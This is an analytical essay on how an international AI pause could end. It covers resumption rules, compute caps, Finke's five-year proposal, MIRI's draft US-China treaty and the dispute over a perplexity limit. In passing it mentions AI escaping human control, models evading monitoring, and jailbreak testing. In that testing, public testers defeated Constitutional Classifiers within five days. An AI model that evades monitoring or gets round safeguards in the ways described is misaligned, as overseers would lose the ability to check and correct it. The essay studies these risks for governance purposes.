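# Leaving the resumption rules of an AI pause to a body created later

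## What an AI pause is, and the ways it could end

An AI pause is an agreed halt to, or limit on, the development of more capable artificial intelligence. People could keep using existing systems, but companies and governments would stop building stronger ones or build them more slowly. Supporters of a pause fear that future systems could escape human control, help someone make a biological weapon or upset the balance between the major military powers. They want time to deal with these dangers before such systems exist. A country that paused alone would risk falling behind, so the more ambitious proposals are for an international agreement centred on the United States and China.

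*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) observes that most proposals for a pause envisage an end to it because AI could also bring large benefits. A pause agreement therefore needs a *resumption rule*, the condition under which its limits relax, in steps or entirely. Nobody has yet written one that all the likely parties would accept. Experts disagree about how dangerous the next systems will be and about what evidence would show that the danger had passed. Some conditions, such as a set date or a year without accidents, are easy to check, but meeting them proves little about safety.

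One response is to start the pause anyway and leave the resumption rule to a *later body*. This is an organisation, set up under the agreement or after it, that writes or applies the rule.

### A cap on computation

Developers create AI models through training, a long computation that adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model performs well. The size of that computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each roughly one addition or multiplication. A *compute cap* forbids anyone to use more than a set number of FLOP to train one model.

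Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, propose such a cap in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and leave resumption to a council of the United States and China. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The limit is thus a little below the compute used to train models that were already in wide use, and the draft would let people keep using those models.

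The parties care about what a model can do, but they use computation as a stand-in because inspectors can look for it. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised, expensive chips, which are much easier to find and count than ideas or software.

### Raising the cap, and leaving the agreement

Resumption is also simplest to picture under a compute cap, because the parties just raise the cap. They might go from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP when the resumption rule allows it, watch what the new models can do, and go to 10²⁶ some years later. The pause would end completely once the cap was too high to constrain anyone. Finke, who calls the resumption rule a relaxation condition, expects a series of gradual increases. Inspectors would keep measuring compute throughout. A pause that banned particular abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself to other computers unaided, would have no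 comparable number to raise.

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a cap on computation left unchanged for five years would then permit models that would have needed 243 times the cap at the start. Raising the cap tenfold has about the same effect as two years of such progress. A cap alone would therefore let AI development resume slowly without anyone scheduling it, which is why Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods.

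Resumption applies to every party, while *withdrawal* is the departure of one state from an agreement that continues for the rest. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, and the treaty continued without it. Negotiators have much more precedent for withdrawal clauses than for resumption rules. Finke reviewed various arms-control and environmental treaties and found that their exit provisions mainly cover a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

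One member's withdrawal from a pause is legally distinct from the end of the pause, but in practice a withdrawal can end the pause, depending on who leaves. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty bound only the United States and Russia, so it ended when the United States withdrew in 2002. An AI pause would probably have many members, but if either the United States or China withdrew, the other would have little reason to stay. A right to withdraw would therefore give each of them something close to the power to end the pause for everyone.

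### Four kinds of ending

The drafters of a pause can write a test for ending it into the agreement, set an end date, leave the decision to a body created later, or plan no end. Each approach has at least one recent example, although not all the examples are international and none is in force.

The best-known test for ending a pause is in the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, released on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Superintelligence here means AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. According to the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence to stay in place until two conditions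 hold. One is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the other is "strong public buy-in".

The wording does not specify who would judge whether either condition has been met. Nor does it specify which scientists count, how many of them can dissent from a broad consensus, or whether a poll, a vote or an act of parliament would establish buy-in. The prohibition may not end before both conditions hold, but nothing obliges anyone to end it once they do. Even the signatories interpret the text differently. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause that campaigners had wanted in 2023.

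More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists once asked AI laboratories to pause "for at least 6 months", which set a minimum length but no end date, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Plan A, a current proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives specific dates. As Gan (2026) summarises it in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI had reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040.

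If a pause ends on a fixed date, nobody has to judge when to end it, but it ends whether or not the danger has passed. A long fixed term may also be hard to maintain. Gan, an economist, models a country that starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a rival that has stopped. Computing power keeps growing during the pause (in the model, it doubles every six months), so after two years a country that cheated would need only 5.7 months to catch up. The less time the other side has to react, the more it must spend on monitoring, and in the worked example the bargain stops being worth its cost after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, but Plan A's pause is meant to last 60. Gan's figures are illustrative inputs, not measurements. Still, the mechanism is plausible wherever chip production continues, and it counts against any pause that drags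 on because nobody can decide how to end it.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress on 23 September 2026, contains two endings. Press coverage concentrated on one of them, the permanent ban on superintelligence. The official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The ban on these systems has no planned end. A later Congress could repeal the law, but the summary describes no provision for doing so.

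The same bill would pause work on less extreme systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that this pause would cover systems whose training used 10²⁵ or more operations, ten times the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Finke recommends a similar arrangement between states, with five years of limits while a new organisation writes the conditions.

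The Sanders pause, then, would end once rules exist. The summary says the rules are to ensure safe development, but it does not require a finding that advanced AI has become safe or specify who would certify that the rules are clear enough. A president could prolong the pause for years by leaving the department's posts empty, or end it in months by rushing out weak rules. The bill would bind only the United States, although it directs the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

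Each of these designs has a *default outcome*, which is what happens if the parties or the later body decide nothing. Under Plan A, the pause lapses on its date. Under the Sanders bill, it continues until the department acts. Under an earlier Sanders bill, from March 2026, it continues until Congress acts. As printed by the U.S. Senate (2026), that bill would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law that protects the public from the dangers of AI.

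The default determines who gains from stalling. If the pause continues by default, those who oppose resumption need only prevent a decision. If it expires on a set date, those who want to resume can simply wait out the negotiations. A rule on who may vote in the later body is therefore hard to assess without knowing what happens when a vote is blocked.

### The politics from September to December 2026

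Leaders of the companies that build advanced AI have asked for a slower pace. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay with a framework for pacing the development of the most capable models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX endorsed it. The proposal was to slow development, not stop it. Amodei also urged the US government not to let China buy advanced AI chips or the machines for making them (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*), a demand Beijing was bound to dislike.

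The state-backed newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was milder, saying on 15 September that no country or enterprise could solve the problem alone and that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026).

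A week later, the subject came up at the UN General Assembly. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, reports that Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI, and that Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

Amodei went further on 6 December, writing on X that if there were a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China", the world should do it (quoted in The News International's *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China*, 2026). Amodei put the chances very low, especially of "keeping it in place for an extended period of time", but added that "we should try". AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that Amodei opposes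 a pause by the United States alone and thinks a global one could give researchers at least an extra year or two to work on safety.

On 8 December, a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether China would agree to such a joint measure. The spokeswoman Mao Ning did not say whether it would. According to Yicai's *中方是否支持各国协作讨论暂停AI开发的有关机制？* (2026), she said that China had noted the remarks, supports exchanges and practical cooperation on AI safety at the United Nations and other multilateral forums, and wants a global framework based on broad consensus.

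Nobody in these reported exchanges said who would decide on resumption. Amodei's conditions concern how a pause starts and how others could verify it. Mao's reference to broad consensus could be read as a view on who should decide, since a framework that needs wide agreement to begin might also need it to change, but Mao did not say so. Among the proposals above from politicians, campaigners or company leaders, only Sanders's two bills assign this decision to a particular institution. One bill gives it to a new department and the other to Congress, both of them American.

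### Starting before the end is defined

The main argument for going ahead without a resumption rule is that the pause can start sooner. If negotiators must first agree on a safety test, they may still be arguing when the systems they fear arrive. An earlier pause gives safety researchers the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, and in Gan's model one year of safety research at the ordinary pace cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. That figure, too, comes from a scenario's assumptions. The later body would also write its rule with knowledge nobody has today.

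However, the later body could fail in several ways. Its members may deadlock, so that the default outcome takes effect whether or not it makes sense. Companies that want to resume, or groups that never want to, may gain control of its decisions. A government that must stop its own industry now, before seeing the resumption rules, may refuse to join because it doubts that the others will keep their commitments. What do states gain and risk by starting a pause before they have defined how it ends, and can the design of the later body change that balance?

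## A proposal for five years of limits while a new organisation writes the conditions

In a paper for a July 2026 workshop in Seoul, Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, recommends a way to start a pause without a resumption rule. A compute cap would apply for five years while a new organisation writes the conditions for raising it. Finke first compares seven kinds of resumption rule, so readers can see what states would gain and give up by putting off the choice.

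### The agreement Finke has in mind

The proposal starts from a compute cap like the one in the draft by Scher and colleagues, with China and the NATO members as parties. A few states outside the agreement would have much less ability to build advanced AI, but enough to matter. Finke thinks it more likely that every state able to host such work would join, because the members would press the others to sign, but chose the gloomier case to check that the design could survive it. In this scenario, the United States is about seven months ahead of China. The parties fear AI roughly as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, but also expect it to raise economic growth substantially.

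Some researchers have proposed hardware that would let each party halt the others' AI systems by withholding a digital key. Finke assumes that no such hardware exists. Without it, a great power that broke the agreement would suffer mainly in its reputation, and Finke is unsure how much that would matter once some states have advanced AI and others do not. The later body therefore could not force anyone to obey its rule, and a government that found the rule intolerable could start training larger models and accept the consequences.

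### Four criteria and seven kinds of condition

Finke judges a resumption rule by four criteria. *Accuracy* is how well the rule tracks the real danger, even when companies spend heavily to meet it and opponents of AI spend heavily to stop them. *Verifiability* is whether everyone can tell that the condition holds and trusts the evidence. *Preservation of sovereignty* is how much freedom the parties keep, including a plausible way out if their view of AI changes. *Precedent* is whether earlier treaties have used a similar condition successfully.

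Conditions that track danger more accurately tend to be harder to verify. Nobody can dispute whether a date has arrived. The state of safety research is much more closely tied to danger, but two honest experts may assess it differently.

Finke gives a qualitative argument for ranking accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. Governments that greatly fear AI will accept intrusive or unfamiliar terms, as the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty did when they agreed to inspections. Governments that also expect large benefits will want a rule that lets them resume once it is safe, which again favours accuracy. Sovereignty still matters because a state that feels trapped can cheat, and nobody can switch off its chips.

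The seven kinds of condition score as follows, with the most important criterion on the left.

| Kind of condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No resumption rule | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
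| A global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Deference to a later body | N/A | High | N/A | Medium |

An agreement with no resumption rule gets a medium score for accuracy because the parties could still end it by unanimous consent, which would be some sign that the danger had fallen. (Its precedent is medium in the table but low in Finke's discussion, though this matters little because precedent ranks last.) A fixed time limit scores badly on accuracy partly because companies expecting it to expire could spend the last years preparing for a burst of development.

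A rule based on incidents could be manipulated, because someone who wanted the pause to continue could cause more of them. One database counted 370 AI-related incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. If few incidents occurred during several years under a cap, that would also be weak evidence about what would happen without one. The global project would replace competing companies with one monitored effort, but it would need cooperation that may be unprecedented, and its managers would still have to decide when to slow down.

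Only progress in preparedness scores high for accuracy. Preparedness is Finke's term for AI safety research together with society's ability to cope with cyberattacks, economic upheaval and other effects of AI. If accuracy matters most, this should be the best condition. But Finke calls determining that preparedness is sufficient "an open problem". Deferring to a new organisation is a way to ask for such a condition before anyone knows how to write it.

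That is also why deference has no score for accuracy or verifiability. Both criteria apply to a condition, and deference is a procedure for producing one. Until the condition is written, nobody can compare it with the real danger or work out whether inspectors could check it. The organisation could later choose a period without incidents, which would have medium accuracy and high verifiability, or a test of safety research, which would have high accuracy and at least medium verifiability. It might also choose a condition worse than any in the table.

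The recommended option therefore has no score on the criterion that Finke considers most important. Its advantages in the table are a high score for sovereignty and a medium score for precedent. The precedent is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose parties left binding limits to later agreements. Finke would instead impose the limits at once and defer only their relaxation, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins. The accuracy of the eventual rule depends on the organisation that writes it, so that organisation's staffing and voting rules matter.

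### The five-year timetable

Finke's conclusion describes the following sequence.

- At the start, the compute cap takes effect.
- Within five years, the parties create the organisation, and it proposes conditions for relaxing the cap. The conditions must address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic developments in society.
- After five years, the parties accept the conditions or fail to agree on them. If they accept, the agreement moves to its next phase, and the organisation determines when the conditions hold.
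- If they fail to agree, they may agree to extend the agreement by two years, or they may terminate it.
- At any time, a party may withdraw because of extraordinary events, on four months' notice.

Finke wants the parties to approve the conditions because some will fear AI more than others, so their joint approval should rule out conditions that are far too strict or far too lax. The basic version requires every party's consent, so any one of 33 governments (NATO's 32 members and China) could refuse. Finke also offers a variation that requires consent from only a chosen subset of the parties, but does not name the subset.

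The four months' notice is meant to let the parties leave in time to stay ahead of a rival state outside the agreement. In Finke's scenario, this state has been well behind, but it obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and begins to build a data centre for them. Finke takes building times from the research group Epoch AI, which put the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre at 12 months and the fastest completed construction of any leading AI data centre at about four months. Finke uses the shorter figure, so a government that gave notice when the rival broke ground would be free of the cap at about the time the rival's data centre was ready.

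Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 international agreements that Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau analysed in 2010. The calculation also assumes a high cap, roughly what a single American data centre now contributes to a leading training run. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a far lower cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, which a rival could reach with a much smaller building. Finke acknowledges that construction could be quicker at a smaller scale. On the other hand, inspectors who could track chips worldwide would detect the rival earlier. Finke would also drop the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of building advanced AI.

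### What the timetable leaves open

After five years, the parties might reject the conditions and fail to agree on whether to extend or terminate the agreement. Finke writes that it "should end after 5 years", which suggests that it would then lapse. But the next sentence presents termination as something the parties may choose, which would be unnecessary if the agreement ended anyway. The default outcome is therefore unclear, and so is which side could gain by stalling.

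Finke also does not specify whether the parties can extend the cap more than once. If they can extend it only once and accept no rule, it ends by year seven. If they can extend it repeatedly, they could keep it for decades, two years at a time, without ever adopting a rule. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed an extension of up to five years. The two governments used it, and the treaty has since expired.

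Finke does not say who would appoint the organisation's staff, who would pay them or how they would vote. The closest the paper comes to a staffing plan is a suggestion, in its discussion of preparedness, that the parties might appoint a council of experts in AI safety. The parties' right to reject the conditions makes these gaps somewhat less serious, but after five years the parties would have the organisation's draft and little time to write another. Once they accepted it, the organisation would also decide whether the conditions held, and Finke mentions no appeal.

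Finke is unclear about how much power the organisation would have. In the abstract it specifies the conditions, but in the conclusion it only proposes them. An organisation that specifies conditions can impose a rule that some parties dislike, so the parties will fight over its membership and voting. If it only proposes them, a single government can block the result, however good the proposal is. The high score for sovereignty makes sense only if the organisation proposes conditions, since a government bound by its decisions would give up a good deal of freedom. The conclusion is probably the better guide to what Finke intends, because it includes an argument for the parties' consent.

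The two passages also differ on timing. In the abstract, the parties create the organisation at the start of the five years, while the conclusion only requires them to create it at some point during that period. If they took four years to create it, the experts would have one year to solve a problem that Finke considers too hard to solve today.

### Why Finke does not write the test now

Finke sketches three technical tests that might one day show that development was safe to continue, and recommends none of them.

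One possible resumption rule would require *provable guarantees*. In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that researchers extract the algorithms hidden in a trained model, state the safety requirements in formal language, and attach a mathematical proof that the algorithms meet them. Such a proof might rule out harmful output or limit its probability. The rule could also require AI systems with these guarantees to deliver a large share of the economic benefit of unrestricted ones. Many AI developers regard provably safe systems as out of reach, so this rule might amount to a permanent ban.

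*Adversarial testing* is more practical. Testers try to make a model produce harmful content, and the model passes if they fail. Finke's example is a trial of Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Testers with good incentives spent about 3,000 hours on it, and although they succeeded in many individual cases, none of them got harmful answers in all ten. The developers then opened a similar challenge to the public, and within five days several people had found strategies that worked on all ten. If negotiators had required 3,000 hours without a complete failure, the rule would have been clear and checkable, but the system's pass would have been misleading because it would have failed a week of public testing.

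The third candidate is *complete interpretability*. Chris Olah and other researchers hope to explain a model's behaviour by listing all the distinct concepts, or "features", that make up its internal computation. A resumption rule could require researchers to explain the outputs of a highly capable model with a complete list of understandable features. Most researchers in the field work on something like this, but they have no agreed and precise way to tell whether a list is complete.

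Each test also covers only part of the danger. Adversarial testing mainly concerns misuse by people, and interpretability mainly concerns AI that acts against its makers' wishes. Neither addresses mass unemployment or a military crisis. Finke suggests that each government might have to submit a report on its plans for these. Inspectors could easily confirm that a report had arrived, but a government could submit one without making any preparations.

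The parties could avoid choosing a test and ask a council of experts for an overall judgement, such as the likelihood that unrestricted AI development would cause human extinction within 25 years. The pause would end once it no longer reduced that likelihood by much. (Finke's sentence as printed reverses the comparison, which would end the pause when it was doing the most good.) But governments may be more or less cautious than the experts, or may care more about jobs than about extinction. Finke expects them to see such a council as a limit on their sovereignty and to be less willing to join.

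The case for waiting therefore depends on people knowing more, and agreeing more, after five years. Finke believes that a survey of American and Chinese experts today would produce contradictory answers with no clear majority, but that opinions will converge as the risks become more apparent. That is plausible but far from certain, because a pause that works will prevent developers from building the systems whose behaviour might settle the argument. Researchers would still learn from existing models, and from the somewhat better ones that improved methods would allow under a compute cap. They would also see how safety research fares under the restrictions, and Finke expects this experience to help in writing a more accurate rule.

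### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026, two leading AI companies began working on the related problem of measuring the capabilities that a limit should restrain. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

Models learn in two main stages. In pretraining, a model reads an enormous amount of text and learns to predict each next token, which is a word or part of a word. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and developers reward good results. Perplexity measures the outcome of the first stage. For a text of N tokens, it is

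perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would forbid developers to go below a certain value. The average inside the brackets, with its minus sign, is the *pretraining loss*, and researchers use the two measures interchangeably.

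OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, built a broader proposal on this idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, which the company published on 30 November. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and would tie the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do. They do not specify where that threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to companies that broke the rules.

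Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the proposal and publishes Anthropic's own loss figures, but argues that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) gives the details.

The first drawback is that loss doesn't measure anything a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined scale of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first even though it was the weaker model. Second, a company could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable, at almost no cost. Third, a limit on pretraining would push companies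 towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce AI that departs from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

Other evidence supports the first objection. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimates how fast the capabilities of models that anyone can download rose when perplexity stayed the same. The rate was about 52 per cent of the overall rate for the best such models, with a margin of 35 to 75 per cent. Ivanov doubts anyone can assume the same of the leading companies' models, but if it were true of them, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differed little in pretraining. A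 limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have allowed most of the company's progress until late 2025.

This history supports Finke's caution. Negotiators who based a rule on pretraining in 2023 would have chosen a sensible measure just before most of the progress started coming from other methods. Perplexity is also relatively easy to measure because it covers only what a model can do. Whether people can still monitor the model is more relevant to a resumption rule, but there is no comparable number for it. 凤凰网 reports that Kaplan would also track overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures relate more directly to the danger, but the parties would still have to decide what result was good enough.

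### Writing an imperfect rule now

Three members of the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, accept most of the criticisms of perplexity but would still adopt a perplexity limit. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) describe how a company could cheat by building an excellent model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give any token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. Auditors would notice this, but they might miss subtler tricks, and it may sometimes be unclear whether a change to the training method counts as cheating.

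Larsen and colleagues answer that a flawed standard can improve, because they expect people to notice the worst abuses and amend the rules. They want an independent third party to apply the limit, and suggest that auditors read the training code and data and try to draw out abilities that a company has hidden. They also argue that a numerical limit, however flawed, is harder to game than a company's promise to write a convincing safety case later. A perplexity limit would leave companies with a stock of unused discoveries that could produce a sudden jump when the limit ended, but Larsen and colleagues think the time gained could still be worth it.

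Larsen and colleagues are discussing how to slow AI development, but supporters of a written resumption rule can make the same argument. The parties could put a provisional rule into the agreement and let the new organisation revise it. Governments would then know roughly what they were signing, and the provisional rule would remain if the organisation's members or the parties could not agree on a better one. Finke's proposal has no such fallback. If the parties reject the organisation's conditions after five years, they can only continue or end the pause without a rule.

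This reply is weak because a mistake in a resumption rule can do more harm than a mistake in a limit. A company that evades a limit gets a better model than it should have, but the limit still slows its more honest competitors, whereas a company that cheats on a resumption test could get the cap raised for everyone. A provisional rule would therefore be safer as a list of minimum requirements than as a complete test. For example, it might forbid raising the cap while public testers can defeat the best available safeguards within a week. Constitutional Classifiers would have failed that requirement, and recognising the failure would not have required a theory of safe AI. The later body would decide what else to require. Finke goes a little way in this direction by listing three dangers that the conditions must address.

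Governments would still have to agree on minimum requirements before the pause began, which would use up some of the time Finke's approach is meant to save. The requirements could also become obsolete, as a pretraining limit from 2023 would have. If changing them needed the consent of all 33 governments, any one government could keep an obsolete requirement in force.

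## A draft agreement that leaves resumption to a council of the United States and China

The draft agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025 reduces the number of governments that must approve resumption from 33 to two. Scher and colleagues leave every later change in the limits to the United States and China because they expect the agreement to adapt faster if few governments must approve each change. Other countries could join the pause but would have no vote on how it ends. The council would exist from the first day, with its members and voting rules already written down.

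### The limits that resumption would relax

Besides the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and the approval requirement above 10²², the draft would bar anyone from adding more than 10²³ FLOP of training to a model that already exists when the agreement takes effect. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were above the main cap, and many of their developers had published them for anyone to download. Governments could not recall the published models, but they could limit how much people improved them.

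Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses, and they set the lower one high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. Sixteen H100s, a type of Nvidia chip common in AI data centres, cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running together, they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ in less than three hours. The draft therefore requires owners to keep any cluster larger than 16 H100s in a monitored facility.

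A complete resumption would require removing other restrictions as well as raising the cap. Article VIII restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips, and developers who train above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list.

### The council and its technical body

Article III creates an Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China. It decides by consensus, so a change fails if the members cannot agree on it. The Council may admit other countries, but each new member would also get a veto.

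The Coalition Technical Body, which is under the Council, would track chips, monitor training and propose changes to the technical rules. The Council would appoint the body's head, the Director-General, for a four-year term, renewable once. Council members would fund the body.

These provisions settle who appoints the staff, who pays them and who votes, all of which Finke leaves open. They also give the two governments more to disagree about. If they could not agree on a Director-General, nobody would have clear authority to propose a new cap, and the draft has no procedure for breaking the tie.

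### One request to raise the cap

Suppose some years into the pause, the United States wants to raise the cap tenfold, to 10²⁵ FLOP. The request would go through these steps.

1. The technical body tests models that developers have trained within the existing limits. Article XIII provides for these tests to inform changes to the thresholds.
2. The Director-General proposes the new cap under Article III. Article IV confirms that the technical body may modify the caps through this process.
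3. The United States and China each decide whether to veto the proposal. They have no deadline and need not give reasons.
4. If either government considers the change fundamental, it can argue that Article XIV requires an amendment. The Council would then send the text to all the parties with an explanation, but only the Council's own members would have to agree.
5. If the cap rises, a company that wants to use the new allowance reports its planned run to the technical body, with its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre must both approve the run in writing before it starts.

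Because of the last step, raising the cap would not by itself allow anyone to train a larger model. Both governments would have to agree to the new cap and then to each larger run. China could accept a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP and then refuse American runs one at a time, and the United States could do the same to Chinese runs.

The draft is less clear about what counts as consent in the third step. Article III requires consensus for the Council's own "proactive" decisions, which suggests that a government could block a new cap by staying silent. But it also gives Council members a veto over the technical body's decisions, which suggests that a new cap would stand unless somebody objected. The commentary on the article supports the second reading, as does MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter version of the agreement from May 2026. The distinction could matter to a government that had doubts but did not want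 to be seen obstructing, though it would hardly matter to one that was firmly opposed.

The technical body could raise the cap only so far, because Article I forbids the parties to develop superintelligence or to allow work that materially advances towards it. A high enough cap would permit models that this article prohibits, so the Council would first have to amend the agreement. The other parties could recommend an amendment, but the Council could ignore them. The United States and China could therefore end the pause, or refuse to end it, without the consent of the other parties, who would have put their chips under inspection for it.

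### Emergency changes, exemptions and reviews

The Director-General can change the caps immediately when waiting would pose a security risk, but the change expires after 30 days unless the Council approves keeping it. The obvious use is to lower a cap after someone discovers a much more efficient training method.

However, the wording would also let the Director-General raise a cap, for example because a country outside the agreement was about to overtake its members. The Council could restore the old cap after 30 days, but it could not undo any training done by then. In 30 days, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations, some 260 times the original cap. Inspectors from both countries would still have to approve the training run, so it is unlikely to take either country by surprise. Even so, it would be safer to let the Director-General only lower caps in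 an emergency.

Article IV also allows exemptions. The technical body may authorise training for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the Director-General considers safe. Exempt runs can exceed the cap under supervision, but either government can veto an exemption. Exemptions may be the most realistic way for development to restart, because the two governments could agree that a particular medical model was safe long before they agreed about AI in general. Companies would also be tempted to exploit them by presenting a general-purpose model as a medical one.

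Every three years after the agreement takes effect, the Council must hold a review conference and invite all the parties. The conference would assess whether the agreement was working. It could put pressure on a government that kept refusing to raise the cap, but Article XIV gives it no power to raise the cap itself.

### Conditions that bind nobody

Scher and colleagues do suggest conditions for ending the halt, but they put them in the paper that accompanies the agreement and leave them out of its articles. The conditions may include:

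- a strong field of alignment research, meaning research into making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, with a record of solving problems over many years;
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work;
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems;
- a globally monitored project to develop AI with due caution.

World leaders might also want solutions to unemployment, concentrated power and international instability. An appendix describes a possible sequence in which the world first solves the problems of superintelligence and then builds it safely, but it includes no test for when to move from one stage to the next.

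The conditions would not bind the Council, which could raise the cap when none of them held or refuse to when all of them did. The closest the treaty text comes to a resumption rule is a phrase in the preamble about preventing superintelligence "under present conditions". The phrase implies that conditions could change, but it does not oblige anyone to respond if they do, and Article I repeats the prohibition without that phrase.

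### When the two governments disagree

Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration, and a change fails without consensus, so the limits continue unless the United States and China agree to relax them. Finke appears to intend the opposite default, a lapse after five years. Keeping the limits in place by default strengthens the bargaining position of whichever government is more cautious. Scher and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it protects the limits from short-term pressure.

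This protection is weakened because a deadlock would also prevent the Council from lowering the cap. If someone discovered a much better training method despite the restrictions on research, the technical body would need to lower the cap to maintain the pause. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, for example, reduced the computation needed for a given ability by an estimated factor of 7.2. A government that wanted to resume could veto the lower cap, and developers could then use the new method to train more capable models under the existing one. The Director-General's emergency powers would delay this by a month.

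The draft also allows factories to keep making AI chips, although it restricts research into better ones. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the weaker side accumulated chips during a long deadlock, deterring it could therefore take more and more monitoring.

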